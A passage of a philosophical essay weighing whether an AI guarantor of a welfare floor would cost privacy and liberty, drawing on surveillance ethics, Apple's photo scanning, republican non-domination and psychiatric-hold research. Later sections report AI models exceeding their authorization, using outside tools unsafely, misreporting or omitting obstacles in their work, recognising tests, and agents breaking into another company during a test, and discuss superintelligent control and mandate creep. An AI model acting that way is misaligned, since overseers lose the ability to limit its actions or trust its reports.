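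The reply that only a machine is watching is partly right. If the guarantor shares nothing it observes, the man's wife and neighbours still know only what he lets them see, and he can still present himself differently at work and at home. The guarantor is the only observer from whom he can't hide anything. That matters little if it is a remote system he never deals with, and much more if the same system teaches his children and keeps him company in the evenings.

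### Harm without a loss of privacy

Even if no privacy is lost when only a machine watches, the guarantor could still harm people by holding information about them, and Macnish thinks such harms can be worse than a loss of privacy. In another version of his café story, the diary belongs to a public figure, who loses his security but keeps his privacy. The stranger hasn't read the diary, but she sees the fear on his face, pretends to have read it, and demands £100,000 to keep quiet.

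Macnish also considers the risk that whoever holds the information will use it. Using a scheme from the philosopher Jonathan Wolff, he asks who would be harmed by a risk, who would benefit from it and who decides whether to take it. The diary's owner fills all three roles while it is in his pocket. Once the stranger has it, she can decide to sell the contents and keep the money, while the owner suffers the harm. Macnish thinks this arrangement is often the most troubling, because it makes the person deciding more willing to take risks.

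A benevolent guarantor would gain nothing by selling secrets, so its position is better than the stranger's. For someone in real danger of falling below the floor, it resembles a government that requires motorcyclists to wear helmets, because the same person bears the burden and gets the benefit, but somebody else decides. A contented hermit who will never need rescue bears the risk of a leak, while people in danger get the benefit and the guarantor decides. That risk is not negligible, because a guarantor that keeps what it learns about 8 billion people would hold the most valuable store of secrets ever assembled.

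Königs (2022), in *Government Surveillance, Privacy, and Legitimacy*, asks what would remain objectionable if all such risks disappeared. He imagines a democratic state that collects data on everyone. Nobody can illicitly view or leak the data, the state uses them only to enforce laws justly, and safeguards prevent later governments from misusing them. Königs admits even this makes him uneasy. But he thinks objecting to it would be irrational, and that the unease comes from experience with real surveillance, which never meets these conditions.

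This case is about as favourable to a guarantor as any could be. It works for the collection of data, which is what Königs meant it to test. He still considers access to the data objectionable in itself, and he agrees with Macnish that access by a human differs significantly from access by a system that cannot understand what the data mean. His thought experiment does not cover a guarantor that can.

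The philosopher Tony Doyle's "perfect voyeur" is closer to such a guarantor. The voyeur watches someone and never does anything harmful with what he learns. Elliott and Soifer hold that he still violates her privacy, and most people would probably agree. The guarantor has a far better motive, since it watches in order to help. That motive might justify the watching, but the person being watched would still lose privacy.

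### How people behave when a machine is watching

Jeremy Bentham designed a prison, the panopticon, in which inmates could not tell whether the warder in the central tower was watching them. He speculated that they would behave as if they were always being watched. Macnish expects state surveillance to have a similar effect. Citizens who fear that the state might read their messages may stay away from lawful demonstrations, conform a little more and keep unpopular opinions to themselves. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. It depends on what people believe, so a machine that discloses nothing prevents it only if people trust that nothing will be disclosed.

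Even if people trusted the guarantor completely to keep what it sees secret, they might still change their behavior because they would know that it acts on what it sees. A couple who have had one mistaken visit may learn to quarrel quietly. A man who dreads rescue may stop writing down his darker thoughts. Such changes would leave people less free in their own homes and make the guarantor's data worse. The guarantor could respond by collecting more intimate data, which would give people more reason to hide.

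In a series of experiments Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek published in 2024, participants who believed an algorithm was monitoring their work felt less autonomous and resisted the monitoring more than participants who believed a person was doing it. The effect weakened when the experimenters presented the monitoring as a way to help participants improve instead of a way to evaluate them. That is encouraging for a guarantor whose purpose is to help, but the experiments involved short tasks. People who had lived under a guarantor since childhood might get used to it, or might never learn to behave in any other way.

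People may also doubt that what they tell a machine will stay private. Tech Policy Press' *The Risks of the Observer Effect from Being Watched by AI* points out that a search history doesn't appear in other people's searches, whereas a private conversation with an AI about grief or money could in theory influence the model and surface in someone else's chat. A guarantor that learned from everyone's lives would have to convince people that this could not happen.

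### Alarms that reveal very little

Engineers can reduce what a guarantor learns. The simplest method is a sensor that sends a single bit, 1 for an alarm and 0 for none. An airport sniffer dog works this way. It smells everything in a suitcase, but its handler learns only whether it sat down.

In the worked example with 800,000 people below the floor, the detector raised an alarm for about 0.11% of people. In information theory, an event of probability p conveys log₂(1/p) bits, so less probable events convey more information. An alarm therefore conveys about 9.8 bits. Nearly everyone would trigger no alarm and so reveal almost nothing, about 0.0016 bits per check. The average across everyone is about 0.012 bits per person per check.

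But a small amount of information can be very intimate. One bit is enough to reveal that a woman's husband beats her. The more demanding the floor, the more sensitive the bit, since "someone in this house has no food" is less personal than "someone in this house is in despair". A series of alarms also reveals more than a single alarm does. If a household raises an alarm at the end of every month, anyone who sees the pattern can guess that its money runs out then. An alarm also has to include a location so that someone can help.

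A related method is to process the data on a device the person owns. A microphone in the kitchen could analyse voices itself, erase the recording within seconds and send only the alarm. The guarantor would then have no central archive that thieves or later governments could open. But the software in the kitchen still receives everything the microphone picks up, and if it understands what is said, it raises the same privacy question as a distant machine.

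The device would also have to be compulsory and hard to disable. Otherwise, a captor would unplug it or put it in a room where nothing happens. The guarantor would have to treat a missing signal as an alarm, and the device would have to check that it was in the right place. So even if the device reveals almost nothing, people lose control over what happens in their own kitchens. On the access account this may be a worthwhile trade-off, but a defender of leeway control would see little improvement.

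Andrew Trask and colleagues gave such methods a general framework in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020). They wanted to let people use information for an agreed purpose without exposing it for any other, and they divided the task into five parts:

- Input privacy means that a system can compute with data without anyone being able to read them. Encryption methods that allow calculation on encrypted data can provide it.
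- Output privacy means that nobody can work backwards from the result to the data behind it.
- Input verification means that the receiver can check that the data are genuine.
- Output verification means that the receiver can check that the system did the agreed calculation and no other.
- Flow governance means that no single party can change the rules about who learns what.

A guarantor built on these principles could compute everyone's alarm bit from data that no human could read. But output privacy conflicts with its purpose, because it has to find the households that stand out, and the blurring that statisticians can use to protect a census would hide them. Output verification would also be difficult if the guarantor were far more capable than the people checking it, and flow governance would fail if the guarantor could rewrite its own rules.

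In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann propose a similar system for detecting new weapons. A decentralised network of automatic monitors would reveal nothing to people unless someone's actions met conditions the public had agreed in advance. They think ordinary surveillance from above tends to lead to abuse, while a fully transparent society, in which everyone can watch the watchers, would check abuse but destroy privacy. They acknowledge that their network would be difficult to build.

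Their precedent is ThinThread, a system that William Binney, then a senior NSA official, started before 2001. It filtered communications automatically and encrypted the data on individuals, which the agency was to decrypt only if a judge found probable cause to connect the person with serious crime. The NSA cancelled it just before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and eventually replaced it with a similar system that had no such filtering or encryption. The agency could drop these protections and keep the monitoring because the two were technically separate. A guarantor's one-bit alarms would be vulnerable in the same way unless it were impossible for anyone, including the guarantor, to replace them with something more revealing.

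### Scanning phones for images of child abuse

Apple came close to running a system of this kind. In August 2021 it announced that iPhones in the United States would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. The phone would turn each photo into a short code, a NeuralHash, meant to stay the same if someone cropped or resized the picture. It would compare the code with an encrypted list of codes for images that child-protection organisations had identified, and attach the encrypted result to the upload. The phone could not decrypt the result, so its owner would not learn whether a photo had matched.

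Apple would not learn of any matches either until an account had about thirty. The company could then decrypt the results and have an employee look at the matching pictures. If the employee confirmed them, Apple would close the account and report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such cases. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion per year.

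In *Bugs in Our Pockets*, published that October, fourteen security researchers, including Schneier, criticized all scanning on people's own devices. They argued that it creates a tool for bulk surveillance whatever its first target, because whoever controls the list can add political leaflets as easily as abuse images. The phone's owner cannot check what the list contains. The researchers also thought that criminals would learn to alter images to evade the scanner, and that malicious people could make harmless pictures trigger it. Within weeks of the announcement, other researchers had already produced unrelated images with identical NeuralHash codes.

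Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. It later explained that scanning everyone's private photos would give thieves new ways to steal data and could lead to demands for wider surveillance.

The plan had privacy protections that a guarantor could not copy. Apple's program searched only for known images on a list and understood nothing about the pictures it scanned. A guarantor could not work from a list, because no list covers all the ways a person can be hungry, captive or in despair. Apple could also wait for thirty matches before acting, because it aimed to catch collectors of illegal images and could still do so if it missed a few pictures. A guarantor could not wait for thirty signs of torture, because by then it would already have broken its promise.

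In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a broader scheme, under which authorities could order messaging services to search for known child abuse images, new ones, and adults' attempts to groom children, even in messages that only the sender and recipient can decrypt. Finding new images or grooming requires a program to interpret the content of messages rather than only match codes. In November 2023 the European Parliament adopted a position that limited such orders to people or groups already under suspicion and exempted encrypted messages. After years of deadlock, the member states' governments agreed in November 2025 on a text that would let companies continue to scan voluntarily but would not compel them to.

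Legislators could retreat in this way because they had promised to fight child abuse, not to guarantee its absence. A guarantor of a welfare floor that watched only suspects, or only the users of companies that chose to scan, would miss people whose captivity nobody suspected.

Both Apple's plan and current practice at AI companies also involve people after an alarm. OpenAI said in *Helping People When They Need It Most* (August 2025) that when its systems detected ChatGPT users who were planning to hurt others, a small team would review the conversations and might refer an imminent threat to the police. At the time, it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. On any of the accounts above, the people such a system flags lose privacy when a reviewer reads what they wrote without their consent. In the worked example, a single round of checks would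 put about 8.8 million people in that position, most of them because of a false alarm.

A guarantor could avoid this by never showing anything to a human reviewer. Then it alone would have to investigate its alarms, decide which were true and act on them. Someone it took from his home by mistake could complain only to the guarantor, unless he was willing to let another person see the file.

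## Is liberty lost if the power to intervene is used well?

Suppose the guarantor never takes anyone from home by mistake. It watches a contented man for eighty years, concludes every day that he doesn't need help, and never interferes with him. Under step 4 it must still hold the power to intervene in his life, and according to step 5 this unused power reduces his liberty. That depends on whether liberty means being left alone or not being subject to anyone's power to interfere.

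### Negative liberty and non-domination

Isaiah Berlin's 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* is the best-known account of negative liberty, or freedom from interference. In this sense the man has lost no liberty, because nobody has ever stopped him from doing what he wanted. According to *Digital Domination* (2025), a rival conception, republican liberty, grew out of the complaint that Berlin's categories overlook a kind of unfreedom. On this view liberty is non-domination, so even an unused power to intervene can make the man unfree.

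Philip Pettit, the leading modern republican, gave three conditions for dominating power, which Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, quotes. One party dominates another to the extent that

1. it is able to interfere with the other,
2. it can do so arbitrarily, and
3. the interference would affect choices that the other could otherwise make.

The dispute is about condition 2. The guarantor meets condition 1 by design, because it must be able to overcome resistance. It also meets condition 3, because a floor can concern whether a person eats, whom she lives with and even whether she stays alive.

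Pettit calls power arbitrary when nothing forces its holder to respect the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. In everyday speech "arbitrary" means capricious, but in Pettit's sense even a benevolent guarantor's power can be arbitrary. If a guarantor overrules a woman because it understands her interests better than she does, and she cannot effectively contest the decision, it has arbitrary power over her. Pettit compares such a person to a horse whose rider leaves the reins loose, letting it go where it likes until the rider decides otherwise.

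Republicans accept some interference. A police officer who stops a driver under a law that citizens made and can repeal does not dominate him. But the guarantor dominates the contented man even though it leaves him alone.

Defenders of negative liberty, such as Ian Carter, reply that an unused power reduces freedom only so far as it makes interference likely, so the number of interventions matters a great deal. In the worked example, one round of checks on 8 billion people raised about 8.8 million alarms. If the guarantor used force after one alarm in a hundred, it would interfere with 88,000 people, and the average person's risk would be about 1 in 91,000. A more accurate detector would reduce the risk further. On this view, using the power well mostly preserves negative liberty, although anyone the guarantor rescued against her will would still lose some.

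Making a guarantor more accurate doesn't reduce its domination of people. Even one that never made a mistake would dominate all 8 billion people, because its accuracy would give them no control over it.

### Sparrow's argument against a friendly master

Many people who worry about superintelligence hope to make it "friendly", meaning reliably well disposed to human beings. Sparrow argues that even if they succeeded, people would have the status of pets. A kind owner may let a dog roam the house, but the dog can do so only as long as the owner allows it.

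Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, reconstructs the argument in numbered steps, which in slightly different words are as follows.

1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. If they should not want anything to dominate them, they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.
4. So they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

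Luck finds that premise 3 rests on two further claims. The first is that people who don't want to be dominated should not want anything to exist that can interfere arbitrarily in their choices. The second is that a friendly superintelligence could interfere in this way.

Sparrow considers several ways friendliness might make the machine's power less arbitrary. It might interfere only when this was in people's interests, but he answers that a dictator who does this is still a dictator. It might also ask people what they wanted and then carry out their decisions, as a civil service does. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but he holds that power is compatible with liberty only when it is "hostage to reason". Those who hold power must give reasons, and citizens must be able to stop them if the reasons do not convince. The last resort is to overthrow them, which nobody could do to a superintelligence.

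Engineers might instead build a machine that could never want to harm anyone. Sparrow doubts that they could, and adds that making its motives permanent would also make permanent any mistake in its idea of what is good for people. His standard for domination is unclear. He writes that the machine would dominate people as long as it could harm them if it wanted to, which would be true even of a machine that could never want to. But he also writes that people would keep their freedom if the machine's design made it impossible for it to want to harm them. By this more lenient standard, a guarantor with provably fixed motives might not dominate anyone, though nobody knows how to build one.

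Sparrow also borrows Pettit's "eyeball test", by which free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. He expects people to fail it with a superintelligence, and to try to please it as pets try to please their owners. That prediction fits a guarantor less well than an owner. Owners feed their dogs partly because the dogs are charming, but a guarantor that helps everyone below a fixed floor has no reason to respond to charm. Someone who wanted to influence it would do better to hide things from it.

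Sparrow concludes that people should reconsider whether to research AI at all. He allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, but says the benefits "would need to be spectacular indeed". A guaranteed end to torture and starvation might be a large enough benefit.

### Luck's reply

Luck applies the argument to God instead of a superintelligence. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Swinburne derives God's goodness from these properties, since a being that knows what is best and is subject to no irrational influence will do it. Even if such a God never intervened, people could not overrule him, overthrow him or meet him as an equal, so Sparrow's reasons apply to him at least as well as to a superintelligence. Anyone who accepts the argument about AI should therefore also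 hope that God does not exist.

Some people do hope that there is no God. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in *The Last Word* (1997) that he did not want there to be one. Luck's argument has no force against them. It challenges people who would welcome a good God, but they can reply that nobody has to decide whether to build God. They can hope that a perfectly good being exists and still vote against building a machine that its designers merely believe to be good.

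Luck also cites Pettit's remark that perhaps only "god-like" or "machine-like" creatures could sustain the republic Pettit had described. Luck takes this to suggest that Pettit might be less worried than Sparrow. But Pettit was acknowledging how hard it would be to live up to his recommendations, not recommending that a machine rule over people.

Luck attacks premise 1 and does not deny that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people. He imagines two futures in which humanity uses a friendly superintelligence to transform itself, becomes decadent, and decides to destroy any alien civilization that might one day threaten its luxuries. In the first, the superintelligence cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or subjugates sentient life everywhere. In the second, it can, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is plainly better, even though the superintelligence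 dominates people in it. He concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much freedom as they can have while something could still interfere when that was right.

He supports this with the example of parents. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents inevitably dominate their children to some degree, because removing the power to do so would also remove the care and intimacy that children need. Luck adds that interference has to be worth the harm it does. It would be wrong to stop a parent from scolding a child slightly too harshly, but right to stop a parent from burning the child with a cigarette.

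The alien example supports a welfare floor's power to stop torturers and captors, because the machine restrains people who are about to harm others. It doesn't show that a competent adult should accept rescue from her own choices, such as a fast that has gone on too long. The case of parents comes closer, but Luck himself says that children are vulnerable in ways that might justify benevolent domination of them but not of adults.

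His example also depends on humanity as a whole being the aggressor. A guarantor under democratic control would be enough to free a woman from a cellar, because most voters want captives rescued. A power that voters cannot control is needed only if the voters themselves would abandon someone, such as a member of a hated minority. That possibility creates a problem for any guarantee, because the floor lasts only as long as citizens want it to if they can switch the guarantor off, and the guarantor dominates them if they can't. A guarantee that holds whatever the cause, including a hostile majority, seems to need the kind of power that Pettit's theory condemns.

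On the liberty half of step 5, Sparrow and Luck agree that people under a friendly superintelligence lose some freedom. They disagree about how much that matters, which the enforcement objection leaves open. Luck, though, isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to dominate anyone. He says only that if it were, he hopes he would not begrudge its existence.

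### What the floor adds to a superintelligence's power

Sparrow's argument is about the existence of a superintelligence, so it applies whether the machine guarantees a floor, does something else or does nothing. The standing power in step 4 has two components, the ability to intervene and the authority to do so. A superintelligence might have the ability to intervene in anyone's life even if nobody had asked it to uphold a floor.

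Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, explains why the power to intervene is so hard to remove. When an ordinary institution dominates people, republicans recommend reforms such as stricter oversight or new officials. But these reforms can't remove domination that comes from the gap in capability itself. A parliament could give itself the right to overrule the machine, but that right would be useless if the machine could outmanoeuvre parliament. Rost concludes that this holds even if the system sincerely tries to carry out its mandate.

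So the cost of the floor depends on what the world would be like without it.

| World without the floor | What the floor adds |
|---|---|
| No superintelligence | The ability to intervene and the authority to do so |
| A superintelligence that people can confine to advice or narrow tasks | Authority, sensors and machines near everyone, and possibly the end of people's ability to confine it |
| A superintelligence that nobody can control | Authority, and the interventions themselves |

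If nobody can control the superintelligence, people have already lost their freedom from domination. Enforcing the floor takes away little more of it, and the objection then covers only the harms of monitoring and actual interference. If people can still confine the superintelligence, the objection remains almost as strong, because enforcing the floor would require giving a system that only answers questions the ability to break down doors.

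Authority to intervene matters even when the guarantor already has the ability, provided the guarantor respects the law, because it will stay out of a house until someone authorises it to enter. A defender of the floor might call the authority a mere formality, but that is true only of a lawless guarantor, which would enter anyway. The enforcement objection assumes a benevolent guarantor, the kind for which authority matters most. Once the guarantor has that authority, a man who bars his door is breaking the law, and his neighbours may have a duty to help the guarantor get in.

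Greater knowledge doesn't settle who should have the authority to intervene. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund's "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of inferring that people who know better have a right to command. A doctor may know that a patient should stop drinking and still have no right to lock up the patient's alcohol.

Authority can also restrain a power that already exists. If the law allows the guarantor to enter a home only to stop violence, a law-abiding guarantor will not enter to tidy up. People might be freer under a floor with a clear mandate than under a superintelligence with no rules about when to intervene.

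### Domination by husbands, captors and employers

Pettit worried about domination by private parties (*dominium*) as well as by the state (*imperium*). A woman held captive in a cellar is subject to her captor's power over all her choices, and he uses it every day. If the guarantor frees her, she exchanges his power for a remote one that may never interfere with her again. She gains on either conception of liberty. Her captor loses the freedom to imprison her, but nobody need regret that loss.

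People who never fall below the floor can gain freedom too. An employer can make a worker accept insults if losing the job would mean hunger. If she knows that she will not go hungry, the threat of dismissal loses much of its force, even if she never needs the guarantee. Similarly, a husband who controls the household's money has less to threaten his wife with if she has the same guarantee. The floor would therefore make more people freer than just the 800,000 below it in the worked example.

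A low floor would still leave much private domination in place. An employer could refuse a promotion, and a husband could humiliate his wife every evening while keeping her well fed and unharmed. The guarantor would have no mandate to act against either.

The two losses are difficult to compare, but Pettit allowed that domination varies in intensity and extent, which at least makes comparison possible. The captor's power is intense and falls on one person, while the guarantor's falls on everyone but hardly ever affects most of them. In the worked example, 10,000 people become subject to the guarantor for each person below the floor. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much freedom each of the 10,000 loses by being subject to a rarely used power. If each loses very little, the captive's claim easily outweighs theirs. The hermit in the hills, whom nobody dominated before, still has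 reason to feel that he has lost some of his freedom so that other people could have theirs.

Someone with private power over another person can also use the guarantor's power against them. A vindictive husband might report that his wife was a danger to herself. Existing laws on psychiatric confinement are open to similar abuse, since they usually depend on reports from people who know the patient.

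### Involuntary hospitalization in Allegheny County

Every American state allows doctors to confine people in a mental health emergency for their own safety or that of others. In *A Danger to Self and Others*, Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025) studied the effects of this confinement in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. A worried relative or neighbour there can call a public hotline, and an official decides whether the report justifies an evaluation. Officials approve 84% of the calls. Police take the person to an emergency department, where a physician can order a stay of up to five days. Friends and family made 48.8% of the referrals in the study, and police officers made 22.5%.

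Emanuel and colleagues examined 16,630 first evaluations from June 2014 to the end of 2023. Physicians decided to hold the patient in 78% of them. Simply comparing held patients with released ones would be misleading, because physicians try to hold the people who are most ill. The researchers instead relied on the fact that patients usually get whichever physician is free next, so chance largely decides whether they get a strict or a lenient one. The most lenient physician held 11% of the patients they evaluated, and 46 physicians held all of theirs.

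Suppose strict physicians hold 90% of their patients and lenient ones hold 60%, and deaths are 0.3 percentage points higher among the strict physicians' patients. The two groups of patients should be about equally ill, so the extra deaths come from the 30% whom only the strict physicians would hold. Dividing 0.3 points by 30% gives a 1 percentage point increase in those patients' risk of death. Emanuel and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this calculation, which compared patients who arrived at the same hospital during similar shifts.

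Over the three months after the evaluation, hospitalization increased the outcomes it was supposed to prevent. It raised the risk of death by suicide or overdose by 1.0 percentage point, from a base of 1.1%, and the risk of a violent crime charge by 2.6 points, from a base of 3.3%. For every 1,000 such patients whom physicians held, that is about 10 more deaths and 26 more people charged with violent crimes.

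Hospitalization may have done harm by disrupting people's lives. Hospitalized patients earned less afterwards, and more of them went to homeless shelters for the first time. The researchers found no evidence that these patients took their medication more reliably or used outpatient care more.

The results apply only to judgment calls, meaning patients whom some physicians would hold and others would release. These were roughly 43% of the people evaluated, according to *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) for “A Danger to Self and Others”*, which accompanies the study. Patients whom every physician would hold may well benefit from being held. The paper is preliminary, covers a single county and leaves out children, people over 64 and anyone evaluated before. Welle stressed that he didn't want people to conclude the county should abolish the power, according to MindSite News' *In Pittsburgh, Involuntary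 Psych Hospitalizations Do More Harm Than Good*.

A guarantor could make the same kind of mistake even with perfect detection. Many of the patients in Allegheny County were probably in distress, and the attempt to help left some of them worse off. To use its power well, a guarantor would have to know both each person's condition and how they would fare if left alone. A superintelligence would presumably judge this better than a physician in a busy emergency department, and it would have gentler options, such as paying the rent or sending someone to sit with the patient overnight. It might also conclude that using any force on some people near the floor would push them below it.

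### Hiding from help

People who fear an intervention may hide the condition that would trigger it. *It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2020) reports on 66 therapy clients who had concealed suicidal thoughts from their therapists. Seventy percent had feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all involuntary hospitalization, which they thought even mild suicidal thoughts might lead to. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if that threat were reduced or controlled. Some of them probably overestimated the danger, but an exaggerated fear still keeps people silent.

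Other groups have similar fears. In *I just held it to myself*, a study of suicidal thoughts around pregnancy and birth, one woman said she played down her thoughts of self-harm because she was afraid "someone was gonna fucking commit me". She believed she was in no danger and that a hospital would make things worse. In *Non-disclosing youth*, 25.9% of the young participants said they kept suicidal thoughts from a mental health professional because they worried about confidentiality.

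Fear of intervention is only one reason people hide suicidal thoughts. Peterkin, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Rates and Reasons for Concealing Suicidal Ideation From Clinicians*, surveyed 6,770 adults in 12 countries who had had suicidal thoughts. The share who had ever denied these thoughts to a clinician or hidden them ranged from 7.2% in Taiwan to 48.2% in the United States. The most common reasons were what the researchers call negative internal experiences, at 35.6%. So even if a guarantor promised never to use force, people would still hide some things from it.

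People may be more candid with a machine than with a person. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* describes a study in which nearly 60% of people who reported suicidal thoughts on an app denied them in a telephone interview less than 24 hours later. A guarantor might lose this advantage, because people could stop confiding in an app once they knew it could send someone to their home.

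Steps 3 and 4 of the objection therefore work against each other. If the floor covers despair, a stronger power to intervene is likely to require closer surveillance, because people will say less about how they feel. If the guarantor could only offer help that people were free to refuse, more of them might ask for it, but some who refused would die. This problem hardly arises for captives, because they want to be found.

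### Narrow triggers

Lawmakers could try to make the power less frightening by limiting when the guarantor may use it. A rule might allow force only to stop an assault or free a captive, and otherwise permit only an offer of help. People would then know what they could safely say.

In *They'll Talk About Everything Else… But Suicidal Ideation*, therapists who treat members of the military and veterans describe telling clients in advance when they would recommend hospitalization, and explaining that suicidal thoughts alone do not necessarily lead to it. Unclear rules can make clients less willing to be honest. A student quoted in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* hesitated to be honest with her counsellor partly because she was attending university outside her home state and didn't know the reporting laws there.

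Narrow triggers limit how the guarantor uses its power, so they help most with negative liberty. They help with non-domination only if something holds the guarantor to them, but Rost describes several ways its mandate might grow. Legislatures may see how well it performs and give it new tasks, each by a proper vote, until little remains for anyone else to decide. In a crisis, the guarantor may exceed its mandate, succeed, and receive approval afterwards. The mandate's boundaries are also vague because problems are connected. A mandate to prevent hunger could grow to include debt, then gambling, then the friends who encourage the gambling.

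The guarantor would also have to stay within its mandate when doing so made its task harder. Current AI systems do not yet do this reliably. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had shown problems with "scope authorization" in internal tests. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe, and at times failed to disclose accurately what it had done. Exceeding its authority and misreporting its actions would both be serious faults in a guarantor, since people can enforce a limit only if they learn when the guarantor has crossed it.

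Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. According to the company's safety documentation, summarised in Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), the new models more often omit obstacles they met when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. These are faults of particular commercial products, and they don't show that a superintelligence would share them. OpenAI did find the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra before releasing it, but testers might find it much harder to detect faults in a guarantor more intelligent than themselves.

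### A right to contest

Pettit considers power arbitrary if the people subject to it cannot effectively contest its decisions. But a guarantor often has to act before any hearing could take place. For example, a man about to jump off a bridge could die before a judge heard the case, and a captor who received notice of a hearing would move his victim.

A person can usually contest an emergency intervention only afterwards. In Pennsylvania, a hospital that wants to keep a patient for more than five days must ask a court, and a hearing usually takes place 3.3 days after the physician's decision. Hospitals asked to extend 51% of the emergency holds that Emanuel and colleagues studied. Magistrates granted 73% of these requests and refused the rest, so the hearings were not a mere formality. But hospitals did not ask to extend the other 49% of holds, so those patients had no extension hearing,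 and they had usually gone home within five days. A guarantor that acted quickly and briefly could likewise interfere with many people before any court considered their cases.

Courts would also have to judge the guarantor's reasons. A magistrate can assess a psychiatrist's testimony because she understands roughly how psychiatrists think. If the guarantor claimed, based on ten thousand small observations, that a woman would have killed herself on Thursday, the magistrate could neither confirm nor refute the claim. Rost argues that several safeguards fail together here. Citizens can't assess the reasons, officials can't evaluate the guarantor's performance, and the person affected can't mount an effective challenge.

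People could still judge the guarantor by its results. Rost discusses the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that an authority can be legitimate if people do better by following it, even if they cannot follow its reasoning. The Allegheny study suggests a way to test whether they do better. Chance had sent similar patients to different physicians, so the study could show that holding borderline patients did harm without anyone having to understand each physician's judgment. A court could order the guarantor to leave a random selection of borderline cases alone and then count the deaths in each group. Some of the people left alone might fall below the floor, which is hard to reconcile with a guarantee. Rost adds that a superintelligence could anticipate and influence the measures people used to judge it. Deaths are harder to manipulate than answers to a questionnaire, but the guarantor might still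 choose which cases counted as borderline.

### Several guarantors

People could have other superintelligent systems oversee a superintelligence instead of doing it themselves. Rost thinks that using several systems with different goals could remove the danger of relying on a single one, and might also change the analysis of domination. Suppose there were three guarantors, each with the detector from the worked example, which misses 0.1% of the 800,000 people below the floor and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. If their mistakes were independent, the number of guarantors required to agree would affect the results as follows.

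| Rule for intervening | People wrongly flagged | People below the floor missed |
|---|---|---|
| A single guarantor decides | 8.0 million | 800 |
| Two of three must agree | 24,000 | 2 |
| All three must agree | 8 | 2,400 |

If the three guarantors made mistakes independently, a majority rule would reduce both mistaken interference and failures to help. A unanimity rule would protect almost everyone from mistaken interference but leave more people without help. But their mistakes would not be independent, because all three would see the same hermit eating alone and might misread him in the same way. If they always made identical mistakes, three guarantors would do no better than one.

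Rival guarantors might also cooperate instead of keeping watch on each other. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* describes an incident in the summer of 2026 in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to be completing a cybersecurity test broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Those agents came from one developer and worked on one task, so they are a poor model of guarantors designed to be rivals. But the incident shows that having many systems does not ensure that any of them will restrain the others. If the guarantors were real rivals, one might defeat the rest, which is partly why Yudkowsky wanted a single Sysop.

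If the guarantors did restrain one another, none could interfere with a person on its own whim, which is a gain by Pettit's standard. But people would still have no control over what the guarantors agreed to do. If all three decided to rescue a woman from her own way of life, she would be no better able to stop them than if there were only one.

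## Guarantees people sign up for

A welfare guarantee could be opt-in. The guarantor would then watch only the people who enrol and could intervene only in their lives, so a woman who doesn't want to be overruled could decline. Heart patients already accept monitoring on these terms, and few people think it wrongs them. If the guarantee is opt-in, "everyone" in steps 3 and 4 of the objection becomes "everyone who has enrolled", and the hermit in the hills, who hasn't enrolled, keeps all his privacy and liberty.

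The reply also does fairly well on the stricter accounts of privacy and liberty. Someone who can cancel whenever she likes still decides whether the guarantor learns about her, so she keeps leeway control. For the same reason, the guarantor's power over her is not arbitrary in Pettit's sense. On the access account, she loses privacy, but she has agreed to lose it. This all depends on her being free to enrol, refuse and cancel.

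### From a button to a contract

An opt-in guarantee can take several forms, which differ in how much the guarantor has to know.

| Design | What the guarantor learns when nothing is wrong | What brings help | Can she refuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm button | Nothing | She presses the button | Yes |
| Regular check-in | That she answered | She fails to answer | Yes |
| Sensor | Whatever the sensor records | The sensor recognises trouble | Yes |
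| Full monitoring with a Ulysses contract | Nearly everything about her condition | The guarantor finds that the conditions she set in advance have arisen | No |

A call button intrudes least on privacy, but it fails if the person cannot or will not press it. In *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor*, Fleming and Brayne (2008) followed 110 people over 90, mostly in Cambridge, England, for a year. Sixty-six of them fell, 265 times in all. In 141 of these falls, the person was alone, could not get up without help, and had a call alarm, such as a pendant or a bell by the bed. They used the alarm in only 28 of those 141 falls. In 38 of the 141, the person lay on the floor for more than an hour, and in 37 of those 38 they had not used the alarm.

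The overall figure slightly exaggerates the problem, because 66 of the 141 falls happened in care homes and hospitals, where staff usually arrived within the hour anyway. But alarms went unused in 78% of the falls in ordinary homes and 59% of those in sheltered housing, where wardens are on call. When people did use their alarms, help nearly always came in time. The one certain exception was a care-home resident who needed more than an hour to crawl around her bed to the bell. This success may partly reflect who was able to call, since people with severe cognitive impairment had about eight times the odds of a long wait on the floor (a rough estimate, with a range from 2 to 31).

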